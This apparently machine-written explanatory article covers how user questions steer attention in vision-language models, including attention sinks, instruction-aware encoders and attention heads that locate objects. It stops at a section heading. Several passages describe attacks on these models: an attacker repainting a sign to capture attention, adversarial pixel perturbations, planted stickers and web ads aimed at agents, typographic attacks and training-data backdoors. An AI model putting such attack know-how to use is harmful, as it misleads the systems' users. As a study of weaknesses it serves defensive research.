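# How user-specified goals steer attention in multimodal models, and how that steering can be exploited

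## How a question reaches an image inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, or actions expressed as tokens, as output. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about documents, operate computer screens and direct robots. In most of these uses, only part of the image matters. If someone uploads a street photograph and asks what colour the dog is, a good answer has to come from the small area that shows the dog. The object or region that a request concerns is its target.

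Asking a different question about the same photograph changes which parts of it a vision-language model attends to. The model computes this attention from its input, so other features of the input can shift it too, such as tiny, calculated changes to the pixels, words on a sign, or a false assumption in the question. Examples planted in the training data can also shift it. This section traces how the model combines the words of a question with the image.

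### From pixels to tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model draw on the encoder's output. Given the street photograph and the question "What colour is the dog?", the encoder cuts the photograph into patches, small squares often 16 pixels on a side, and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then mixes information among the patches, so that the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the animal around it. Next, a projector, usually a very small network, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are the image tokens.

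*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studies a typical model, LLaVA-More, which joins a CLIP-family encoder to an 8-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 14-pixel patches. The language model therefore receives close to 600 image tokens, followed by the handful of text tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up the question.

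The language model then treats image and text tokens alike. Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. The attention step adds information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks one ("brown", say), appends it to the sequence and runs again to produce the next.

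### The attention formula

The attention step is where the question and the picture meet. Each layer contains many attention heads, small units that gather information separately. A head multiplies each token's current vector by three matrices, which training has fixed, and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query expresses what the token is looking for, the key expresses what a token has to offer, and the value is the content that it passes on if another token draws on it. For a token *i* gathering from tokens *j*:

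$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The score *s* is the dot product of the query and the key, which grows as the two vectors align. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each vector, keeps scores in a workable range. *M* is a mask, explained below. The middle expression is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights. The output *o* is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers, and the layer adds a transformed copy of it to token *i*'s vector.

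In an invented example with three image patches, suppose a text token in one head gives the cat patch a score of 2, the dog patch 2 and a shop sign 1. The exponentials are about 7.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the user then asks about the dog in the same picture, the word "dog" changes the text token's vector and therefore its query. Suppose the new query adds 2 to the dog's score. The weights become 0.11 for the cat, 0.84 for the dog and 0.04 for the sign.

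Then an attacker repaints the sign so that its key matches the query better, which adds 4 to the sign's score. The sign's attention weight rises to 0.71. The dog's weight falls to 0.26 even though its score hasn't changed, because the weights must sum to one. Since the softmax is exponential, modest differences in score produce large differences in weight. Adding 2 to a patch's score multiplies its weight relative to any other patch's by about 7, and adding 4 multiplies it by about 55.

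No single softmax decides an answer in a real model. A language model of LLaMA's size has about a thousand attention heads, and only a few of them, mostly in the middle layers, seem to contribute much to locating things in the image.

### One sequence or separate layers

LLaVA-More puts image and text tokens in a single sequence. The main alternative, which Flamingo (2022) made well known, keeps the image out of the sequence and inserts extra cross-attention layers between the language model's own layers. In these layers, the text tokens supply the queries, and the encoder's output supplies the keys and values. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) describes the trade-off between the two designs. A simple projector takes little compute to train but produces a long sequence for the language model to process, which increases the compute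 needed for every answer. Cross-attention layers avoid the long sequence but add many parameters to train.

The designs also differ in how they divide attention weight. A single-sequence model spreads each text token's attention across the image patches, the user's words, the system's instructions and everything the model has written so far, while a cross-attention layer spreads it across the patches alone. In both designs, text tokens receive information from the image, but the image patches usually receive none from the text.

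For the single sequence, the reason is the causal mask. A language model writes from left to right, and the mask stops each token from attending to later ones, which would give away the answer during training. It sets *M* to zero where token *j* is at or before token *i*, and to minus infinity where it comes after. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) write out the mask for the common case in which the image tokens come before the text. Every word of the question then comes after every image token, so the image tokens can't attend to the question.

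The image tokens are therefore the same at every layer of the language model, whether the user asks about the dog, the cat or the weather. Their keys and values don't depend on the question, which can change only the queries of the text tokens that come after the image. In the three-patch example, the user changed a query and the attacker changed a key. Someone who controls the image can also change the values, since they too come from the pixels, and so change the content that a patch passes on when it receives attention weight.

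This limit depends on the order of the prompt and the design of the model. Putting the question before the image lets the image tokens draw on the question. Some encoders also take the user's text as input, as in InstructBLIP, whose connecting module extracts features to suit the instruction. *Q-Mask* (2026) describes a model for reading text in images in which the image tokens draw on the question through cross-attention, and the model marks out the relevant area before it writes any of the answer. Pei and colleagues took a model trained with the ordinary mask and changed the mask to let image tokens attend to the text that follows. The model's score on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, rose from 32.0 to 38.5, but its score on OCR-VQA, a similar test, rose only from 22.5 to 23.0. Preventing image tokens from attending to the question therefore hurts performance on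 some tasks, but it is hard to say how much in general.

### Three things that go by the name of attention

An attention map displays the weights on the image tokens as a picture, with higher weights shown brighter. It shows only one of at least three things that "where the model looked" can mean, each of which is measured differently. The other two are the location the model outputs when a user asks it for a point or a box, and the regions whose removal changes the answer.

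*AnswerMap* (2026) tests whether a model's attention map is high at the point the model names when asked to find an object. Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight model, pointed at described objects in 800 pictures. The score is the chance that the map ranks the named cell above a random one. Attention at the model's best layer scored 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, it scored 0.63.

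For the removal test, they took TextVQA questions that the smaller model had answered correctly, laid an eight-by-eight grid over the image and greyed out the eight cells with the most attention. The answer changed in 19% of cases, against 8% for random cells. The figure was 53% for a competing map, made by showing the model one horizontal or vertical strip at a time and asking whether the thing in question was there. That result calls for some caution because the map is the paper's own invention, but plain occlusion, a much older method that covers one cell at a time and measures the change in output, reached 49%. The attention maps also describe whole layers, which can obscure one useful head among many useless ones.

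Other studies find the same gap with different methods. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used causal tracing, a family of methods that corrupt a model's input or internal values to learn which of them the output depends on. The image tokens with the strongest effect often lay outside the target. In medicine, where a doctor may rely on a heatmap to check a report, *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three checks on the heatmaps of several VLMs. Two compared the heatmaps with areas that radiologists had marked, and the third covered the X-ray one patch at a time, 256 times per case. Every VLM failed at least one check, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

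The attention weights still matter, because the model needs the information it gathers through them. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. But it found almost no correlation (0.001 over 3,090 examples) between how sharply focused the attention map was and whether the answer was correct. Contrary to common belief, then, the sharpness of the map doesn't help predict when the model will be wrong.

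Some attention maps do show which parts of an image the answer depends on. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) adds a component called a visual grounder to a VLM. Accuracy on a test of small details in large photographs fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the regions the grounder attended to were masked, but by only 6.1 points when the same number of random regions were masked. The grounder was built to find regions, which probably explains why its map does so much better than the raw attention weights of a general language model.

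Removal has its own blind spot. If the picture contains the answer twice, greying out either copy changes nothing, and both copies look unimportant.

### Attention sinks

Much of the mismatch comes from what *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls visual attention sinks. These are image tokens, mostly in the background, that draw heavy attention from every word in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, in the same places whether the word is "knife" or "cup". The name comes from a similar effect in language models, where the first token of a text or a stray comma receives far more attention than its meaning warrants. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the sinks hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens hurt it badly.

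The usual explanation, given in *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026), is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to gather. The surplus therefore tends to collect on tokens that are visible at every step.

A token can hold most of the attention weight and still contribute little to the output, because the output is a sum of weights times values. Suppose the three-patch example, with the question about the dog and no attacker, also includes a patch of sky with a score of 6. The sky takes 0.86 of the weight and leaves the dog with 0.12, so on the attention map the sky is bright and the dog is barely visible. But if the sky's value vector is a twentieth as long as the others, the sky contributes only 0.04 to the output, while the dog contributes 0.12. The relative proportions of the cat, the dog and the sign are the same as before the sky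 was added.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten VLMs and counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the target and drew at least a hundred times its even share of attention. In seven of the models, the sinks drew between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest. The sinks differ from other image tokens in their keys, which point in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's text sink. When the researchers copied the text sink's key into eight random image tokens, those tokens drew over 90% of the attention on the image, which showed that the key's direction is the cause.

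They also removed the sinks by editing that one direction out of the keys. In four models, the freed weight went back to the text sink and accuracy changed by at most three points. The sinks had supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. The attention map, however, changed a great deal. Its brightest image token never fell on the target before the edit, but did in 16% to 72% of the pictures afterwards, depending on the model.

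The two teams disagree on whether the wasted weight is worth recovering. Kang and colleagues moved it onto the rest of the image, in heads they had identified as focused on the image, and saw small gains on almost every test. On GQA, for example, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 62.0 to 63.5. Zhang and colleagues forced the freed weight onto the image in newer models. Attention on the target rose by as much as 2.6 times but accuracy did not change, so putting more weight on the right patch does not seem to reliably improve answers.

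Not all sinks are empty. In Gemma-4, most layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so the question cannot reach the text sink. Some image tokens take over its role, but their values are of ordinary size, and removing them changes the output. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found another kind of sink that forms in the encoder, where patches attend to one another without a causal mask. Three to five tokens per picture leave the encoder with unusually long vectors and then receive about seven times the usual attention in the language model. These tokens carry a rough summary of the scene, and in pictures of cats they decode to words like "cat". The model did well on broad questions about simple pictures when given only these tokens, but did better on questions about small details without them. A bright spot on an attention map can therefore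 be an empty sink, a summary of the whole scene, or the actual evidence for the answer, and its brightness alone is not enough to determine which.

### What an attacker can control and know

Attacks on this mechanism differ first in what the attacker can change. Someone who supplies the whole image, such as by posting a picture that others will feed to a model, can alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice. This adversarial perturbation changes the keys and values of all the image tokens at once. The causal mask keeps those tokens the same for every question, so the attacker can prepare the perturbation before knowing what anyone will ask, though its effect still depends on the queries that the question produces.

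Control over part of a scene is more limited but often more realistic. An attacker may stick a printed pattern on a table in front of a robot, buy an advertisement on a web page that a computer agent will visit, or write misleading words on a label. These changes affect only some of the image tokens. Physical changes must also work despite differences in camera angle, distance and lighting.

Text, by contrast, affects the queries. The system should normally obey only the user's own request, but text also arrives from web pages and documents, and a user can repeat a false claim in good faith. Asking the colour of a dog that is not in the image, for example, can mislead the model without any attacker. Training data has a deeper effect than any of these inputs because it shapes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Someone who plants examples in that data can install a backdoor,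 which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears.

What an attacker knows about the model matters as much as what access they have. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, so they can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the pixels step by step toward the result they want. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, so they must use trial and error or prepare the attack on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because many VLM developers publish their models' weights and many closed systems may share an encoder with an open one.

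Papers report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials that met the attacker's stated aim. The aim may be any wrong answer, or one particular sentence or click, which is far harder to produce. The rate for a white-box change to a whole image is not comparable to the rate for a printed sticker shown to an unknown model, even when the percentages match.

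## Image encoders that read the instruction

*Loop to Look Better* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image encoder that isn't given the question has to preserve the evidence needed to answer it, without any indication of what that evidence is. The language model can't recover a detail missing from the image tokens, however long it reasons. Several teams have therefore given the question to the encoder as well.

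### What a fixed encoding leaves out

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) measured the loss with a retrieval test in *Steerable Visual Representations*. They used an image editor to add a small object, such as a bowl of fruit in a kitchen, to photographs of six kinds of scene. They then used the encoder's summary vectors to match one kitchen with a fruit bowl to another, among hundreds of kitchens that mostly contained other objects. DINOv2, a widely used encoder trained on images alone, succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Its vectors mostly encoded the kind of scene. When the team added small cross-attention layers that let the encoder's image patches use a short description of the object, the score rose to 96%.

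This test probably exaggerates the problem for a VLM, because it compares a single vector per picture. A model like LLaVA passes a vector for every patch to its language model, and the vectors for the fruit bowl's patches may well still encode the bowl.

InstructBLIP (2023) was an early attempt to use the instruction sooner. Its connecting module, a small network called a query module, adapts to the instruction and uses 32 learned vectors to gather information from the encoder's output. But Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues point out in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) that the encoder itself still doesn't use the instruction, and that the module's output is the same size however detailed the picture is. QA-ViT (2024) went further by feeding the text into the encoder's upper layers.

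### iGVLM: scaling and shifting features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *iGVLM*, condition every layer. Their system follows the design of LLaVA-1.5 but runs two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one that ignores the instruction and one that uses it. CLIP's text encoder first compresses the instruction, cut off at 77 tokens, into one summary vector. A linear projection converts this vector to the image encoder's format. From the result, each layer computes a scale γ and a shift β, which it applies through adaptive layer normalization. In the form that Ye and colleagues give:

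$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{AdaLN}(h) = (1+\gamma)\odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta$$

Here *h* is the vector of one patch, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. These encoders already use ordinary layer normalization, which puts the entries on a common scale. The adaptive version then multiplies each entry by its own factor and adds its own offset.

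A single entry rarely records just one property, but suppose that one entry of the dog patch records colour, with a normalized value of 0.5, and another records shape, with a value of 1.5. The question "What colour is the dog?" might produce a γ of 1 for colour and −0.5 for shape, with no shift. The entries become 1.0 and 0.75, so the colour entry is now larger than the shape entry.

The scale and shift come from one summary of the instruction, so the cat and the shop sign get the same values as the dog. The modulation therefore strengthens a kind of feature across the whole image rather than at a particular location. It can still indirectly change where the encoder attends, because the attention step computes its queries and keys from the altered vectors.

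The outputs of the two copies then meet in a sum:

$$y = Z(\mathrm{Norm}(y_{c})) + y_0$$

The term *y₀* comes from the copy that does not use the instruction, and *y_c* from the copy that does. *Z* is a linear layer whose weights start at zero, so the language model initially receives exactly what plain CLIP would give it. The pretrained encoder, which Liu and colleagues describe as frozen, is frozen only in the first stage of training. In the second stage, they train all components together.

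On MMStar, a multiple-choice test designed so that its questions can't be answered without the image, iGVLM beat the model it was built on and two earlier methods. One of those methods, DyFo (2025), uses other models to search the image step by step.

| Method | MMStar, 7B language model | MMStar, 13B | Throughput, 7B (items per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 13.5 |
| QA-ViT | 31.5 | 35.9 | 12.9 |
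| DyFo | 33.0 | 34.6 | 0.49 |
| iGVLM | 34.7 | 36.4 | 11.1 |

The lead over QA-ViT shrank to half a point on the larger model. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the score rose from 16.8 to 21.3, but both are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Gains on older tests were smaller. The GQA score, for instance, rose from 62.0 to 62.8 with the 7B model and fell slightly with the 3B one.

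Liu and colleagues also built a test, MM4, with four questions about each of 180 images, which should suit an encoder that adapts to the question. The 13B iGVLM answered all four questions correctly for 23 images, against 18 for LLaVA-1.5, and the 7B and 3B versions led by four images and two. However, when the standard was at least three correct answers, LLaVA-1.5 won at all three sizes (77 images to 71 at 13B). Liu and colleagues claim that iGVLM's advantage grows as the standard gets stricter, but differences of a few images in 180 are weak evidence either way.

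In their ablations, which removed one part at a time, the 13B model still scored 35.1 on MMStar without adaptive layer normalization, keeping 2.3 of the 3.6 points it had gained over LLaVA-1.5. If removing it also cut off the instruction, as the design suggests, then most of the gain came from something else, perhaps simply the second encoder.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues ran a cleaner control on an encoder whose image patches attend to the question's tokens in every layer. They compared a VLM using this encoder with the same VLM trained for the same number of steps on the same data, but without text in the encoder. Adding the question raised the average score from 60.5 to 62.0, and the score on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, from 68.6 to 73.9. A version whose encoder received a row of repeated letters instead of the question did the same amount of computation but scored 60.3,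 so the question itself produced the gain here.

Larger gains are possible on tasks that require looking carefully at the image. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar scale-and-shift method on generated puzzles such as mazes, counting and path tracing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 49.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.0% when the question also modulated the encoder. Running part of the encoder repeatedly raised the score to 64.6%.

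### Language tokens inside the encoder

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) adds the instruction to the image encoder's input as extra tokens alongside the image patches. Its system, LIVE, starts from SigLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. SigLIP's text encoder turns the instruction into a vector, and a linear layer converts that vector into tokens of the same width as the patch vectors. The image encoder has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to the language tokens at every layer. Each patch can also take a different amount from them, whereas iGVLM applies the same scale and shift to every patch.

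The encoder's output is again a single vector. LIVE compares it with the vectors of candidate answers and picks the closest, without using a language model. It therefore takes little compute to run, but it is not a VLM in the usual sense, so its results may not apply to standard VLMs.

Training it required triplets of image, question and answer. Mao and colleagues showed ImageNet photographs to Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked it for a numbered list of interesting visual questions with their answers. A picture of mugs on a shelf, for example, produced questions about the colour of the middle mug and whether any of them held coffee. This gave about 16.4 million triplets. For an image and question *i* and an answer *j*, training then minimizes the average of

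$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-y_{ij}(t\, z_i\cdot a_j + b)}}$$

where *z* is the encoder's output, *a* is the answer's vector, and *t* and *b* are learned constants. The label *y* is 1 if the answer belongs to that image and question, and −1 otherwise. The loss pulls matching vectors together and pushes others apart. Since one photograph appears with several questions that have different answers, the encoder can't do well by producing the same vector every time.

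Mao and colleagues illustrate the effect with an apple that carries a label reading "iPod". SigLIP's attention stays the same because it receives no instruction. In LIVE, attention from the language token concentrates on the label when the instruction is to find the text, and on the apple when the instruction is to identify the fruit. The training data did not mark where to look. An accuracy test supports the attention map, which is weak evidence by itself. The team printed the names of ImageNet categories on pictures of other things and measured how often the model named the printed word. LIVE did so in 39.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% for SigLIP 2, the model it started from.

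LIVE's headline result is on MMVP, which pairs nearly identical pictures that differ in one detail, such as whether a cartoon character has its tongue out. LIVE scored 76.3%, SigLIP 37.0%, and the best earlier system, BRAVE, which combines five encoders, 42.0%. The 34-point lead over BRAVE is probably overstated. Mao and colleagues put chance at 50%, but every baseline average they quote is lower, which suggests that the older scores count a pair only when both pictures are right. The category scores also suggest this, since the baselines' are all multiples of one fifteenth, which fits a count out of 15 pairs, while LIVE's include 76.7% and 83.3%, which fit a count out of 30 single pictures. Even if each of LIVE's errors fell in a different pair, getting 23.7% of pictures wrong would spoil only 47.4% of pairs, leaving LIVE with about 53% of pairs entirely right and a lead of roughly ten points.

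A base-sized LIVE scored 71.2% on GQA, compared with 63.3% for LLaVA and 49.5% for InstructBLIP, which are both far larger. This comparison is also uneven. Mao and colleagues used only 500 GQA questions, and picking from a set of candidate answers is easier than writing one.

They also varied how specific the instruction was. Replacing the real question with the neutral "Caption the image" cut the GQA score from 67.4 to 13.1. Using a question about the image's category, with bare category names as answers, cut it to 2.7. The first drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because without the question nothing indicates which of many true facts about the picture to output, and plain SigLIP does about as badly. On MMVP, the neutral instruction lowered the score only from 69.5 to 65.1, while the version with category names scored 54.7. Detailed answers in training seem to account for more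 of the MMVP score than specific questions do.

### How early the text has to enter

Mao and colleagues inserted the language tokens at layer 1, 4 or 8 of the 12-layer base-sized encoder. With later insertion, the GQA score rose from 67.4 to 68.2 and the MMVP score fell from 69.5 to 68.7. They conclude that early insertion helps with fine detail and later insertion with relations between objects. That may be right, but the GQA difference is only four answers out of 500.

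Ruthardt and colleagues found that adding text inside the encoder worked better than adding it after the last layer. On the kitchen-style retrieval test, DINOv2 scored 96.0% with early text and 93.3% with late text. When the task was to tell one particular mug from other mugs, with a detailed description as the prompt, it scored 58.1 with early text and 36.6 with late text. When the prompt was only the word "mug", early text had almost no advantage. The text seems to need some encoder layers after it, especially when it specifies a fine detail, but which layer it enters at matters little.

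### The cost of encoding again

A standard VLM can encode a picture once and answer any number of questions about it. The multi-turn experiments in *Bottlenecked semantic compression by representation reconstruction* (2026) do this, using one set of image vectors per image. If the image tokens come before the question, the language model can also reuse their keys and values. An instruction-aware encoder prevents both kinds of reuse, because each new question produces new image tokens that the language model must process from scratch. iGVLM's drop in throughput from 13.5 to 11.1 therefore understates the slowdown in a long conversation about one picture.

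Reusing the first encoding would avoid processing the image again, but the first question may have suppressed information needed for the second. When Ruthardt and colleagues gave their encoder the name of a wrong object, retrieval accuracy fell by 48 points, to about the level of plain DINOv2. LIVE also depended on its instruction, with one version classifying 68.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly when told to classify the main object but only 49.3% with no instruction. iGVLM's unmodulated copy should offer some protection, since its features always remain in the sum. Without that copy, the score on VQAv2, a general question-answering test, fell from 80.2 to 60.2. Neither LIVE nor iGVLM tested an encoding made for one question on a different one.

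A compromise is to give the encoder a general instruction and leave the specific question to the language model. Thirukovalluru and colleagues asked their encoder to summarize the details of the image, and kept 1.0 points of their earlier 1.5-point gain. Another option is to change the prompt instead of the encoder. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the image and question in the prompt, so that the second copy of the image can attend to the question. The average score rose for all twelve models tested, with gains of up to 5.6 points on one mathematics test, but the prompt is longer. Even a blank second image could help, so some of the improvement comes from extra computation.

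### Tests against deliberate attacks

Liu and colleagues report no attack on iGVLM. Mao and colleagues tried a simple typographic attack, placing a sticker with the wrong category name in the middle of ImageNet pictures to mislead the model. SigLIP 2 classified 48.3% of these pictures correctly, and LIVE classified 51.5% correctly when instructed to ignore the text. This gain is small, given that LIVE's attention had appeared to move cleanly off the "iPod" label.

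Neither team tried adversarial perturbations. Because these encoders can produce different image tokens for different questions, a single alteration that an attacker makes to a picture in advance may work less reliably. But text that reaches the instruction can now change what the encoder extracts, as well as how the language model uses it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that LIVE cannot detect or refuse a malicious instruction.

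## Finding the attention heads that locate what the user asked about

Most VLMs still encode the image without the question, so the language model's attention heads have to pick out the relevant image tokens. A whole layer's attention map can hide the few useful heads, so several teams have scored heads individually, then switched off the highest-scoring ones to see what the model loses.

Earlier research on text-only language models found that fewer than 5% of a model's attention heads retrieve the relevant passage from a long text. With these retrieval heads turned off, the model still writes fluently but gets the facts wrong. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalent heads in VLMs and called the ones they found visual retrieval heads.

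### Scoring a head against the correct box

The task is visual grounding. The model receives a photograph and a phrase such as "the dog on the left", and writes the coordinates of a box around that object as text. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the reference box is at least half of their combined area. An otherwise perfect box shifted sideways by a third of its width just passes.

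The task suits this purpose because human annotators have already drawn the correct box, which tells the researchers which image tokens the model needs. For each head *h* and example *s*, they compute

$$\Theta_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t\in Q_s}\ \sum_{j\in K_s}\alpha_h(t,j), \qquad \bar{\Theta}_h = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\Theta_h(s)$$

Here *K* is the set of image tokens whose patches overlap the correct box, *Q* is the set of output tokens (the model's answer), and α is the attention weight from output token *t* to image token *j*. The inner sum adds up the weight inside the box. The score averages this sum over the output tokens, then over the examples in *S*.

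Suppose the correct box covers three image tokens and the model writes two output tokens. In one head, the first output token gives the three image tokens weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.6 in total, and the second gives them 0.4 in total. The head's score on this picture is the average, 0.5. If it scores 0.3 on a second picture, its overall score is 0.4, the average across the two pictures. Another head might put 0.9 of its weight on an attention sink outside the box and 0.01 on each token inside the box, for a score of 0.03. Real scores are far lower. In the four models that Park, Choi and colleagues studied most closely, at most 4% of heads scored above 0.005.

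They used 200 annotated pictures to rank the heads, but five to ten pictures gave nearly the same top twenty.

### Masking the top twenty heads

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right place. To test whether the model depends on the highest-scoring heads, Park, Choi and colleagues set the outputs of the top twenty to zero at once and left the rest of the model unchanged. Twenty heads are 2.6% of the total in a model with 784 heads and 1.7% in one with 1,152. For comparison, they also zeroed twenty random heads. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs and phrases.

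| Model | No masking | 20 random heads masked | 20 visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |
| Magma-8B | 68.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 93.0 | 91.6 | 21.4 |
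| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.0 | 86.8 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 86.4 | 85.8 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a loss of up to 80 percentage points, but InternVL3-8B lost nearly 85 here. The claim of "eleven VLMs and five benchmarks" is a little generous, because only the first four models were tested on all five. The other seven were tested only on RefCOCO, with 500 pictures each. Still, the result held for the first four models on every benchmark. On Toloka, whose phrases come from crowd workers, InternVL3-8B fell from 81.2% to 1.6%.

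Masking the top five heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its RefCOCO accuracy only to 79.3%, but masking the top ten lowered it to 9.7%. The remaining heads may compensate for the masked ones until too few are left, or the sixth to tenth heads may matter more than the first five. The experiment masked heads cumulatively, so it can't separate these explanations.

Models built on the same language model have their retrieval heads in much the same positions, even when their image encoders, projectors and training differ. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both build on Llama 3. Masking Magma's heads at the twenty positions found in LLaVA-NeXT took Magma from 68.8% to zero, a larger drop than masking Magma's own top twenty caused. The positions therefore seem to come largely from the language model rather than the visual parts added to it. The larger drop also shows that the score does not rank heads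 exactly by how much the model needs them.

### Well-formed boxes in the wrong place

When Park, Choi and colleagues sorted the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made under masking, they found that it almost always still wrote a valid box, but in the wrong place. This suggests that masking had not simply broken the model, which should have garbled its output. The likely reason is that the brackets, the commas and the number of coordinates are the same for every picture, so the model can produce them from its instructions and training, without the image. Only the coordinate values depend on where the object is, and that information no longer arrives. A program that checks the format of the answer would not detect the failure.

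The same heads matter for questions that don't ask for a box. On Spatial457, a test about computer-generated scenes, masking the retrieval heads cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 78.2% to 36.9%, while masking random heads cut it only to 76.4%. Masking the retrieval heads lowered accuracy in all four models on all seven question-answering tests, but usually by much less than on box drawing. On MMStar the losses ranged from 10 to 20 points. Asked about the colour of a purple utility bike, the masked model wrote that the bike was "not clearly visible".

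### Reading attention from the answer or from the question

Earlier methods for finding heads differ mainly in which tokens' attention they measure. Park, Choi and colleagues compared scoring heads from output tokens with scoring them from question tokens. With twenty heads masked, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 51.1% when the heads were chosen by question-token scores and 20.4% when they were chosen by output-token scores. The gap was 14 points on InternVL3.5-8B, 7 on InternVL3-8B and almost zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

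The attention signal that locates what the user asked about appears to be strongest while the model is producing its answer, plausibly because of the causal mask. In "the dog on the left", the token for "dog" comes before "left" and can't draw on it. If the picture shows two dogs, the model can't tell at that point which one the user means. Output tokens come after the complete phrase, so they can draw on all of it, and the model needs the dog's location to write correct coordinates.

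However, the advantage depends on how many heads are masked. With fifty masked, ranking the heads using question tokens led to more damage on two of the four models. The masking also doesn't show *when* the heads matter, since it isn't limited to when the model is writing.

The way heads are scored matters on InternVL3.5-8B, although Park, Choi and colleagues say that their other choices made little difference. Instead of summing the weight inside the box, one can check whether the single most-attended token lies inside it. Twenty heads chosen by this check left accuracy at 64.0%, compared with 32.0% for the sum. Attention sinks may explain the difference. A head that gives most of its weight to a sink and the rest to the target fails the check but still scores above zero on the sum.

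### Localization heads

The team that described visual attention sinks had already looked for heads of this kind without using the correct boxes to choose them. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they took the attention of the last text token in the prompt, which can draw on the whole phrase, and applied two criteria. A head first had to give the image as a whole enough attention. Its attention also had to be compact, which they measured by spatial entropy. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped touching patches into clusters, and computed

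$$H = -\sum_{i} P_i \log P_i$$

where *P* is the share of the marked patches that belong to cluster *i*. Twenty marked patches in a single cluster give an entropy of 0, and the same twenty in four clusters of five give about 1.39. For each of 1,000 pictures, the team noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and they called the heads that came up most often localization heads.

These criteria don't check whether a head attends to the right object, and attention on a lone sink patch would also have an entropy of zero. But the more often a head was selected, the better its attention tended to overlap with the objects' true outlines, with rank correlations above 0.7 in all the models tested.

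The attention maps of just three such heads, smoothed and added together, were enough to draw a box without further training. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method got 86.5% of RefCOCO boxes right. Shikra-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to write boxes, got 87.0%, and the best earlier training-free method got 65.0%. Across ten VLMs, the method's lowest score was 73.2%.

The attention maps of a few heads reveal the location of what the user asked about, but this doesn't show that the model uses those heads to answer. Park, Choi and colleagues make this objection, and when they tested four VLMs, masking localization heads did much less damage than masking visual retrieval heads. Part of the difference may come from the tokens used for scoring, since one method measures attention before the answer begins and the other measures it during the answer.

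### Identifying an object and locating it

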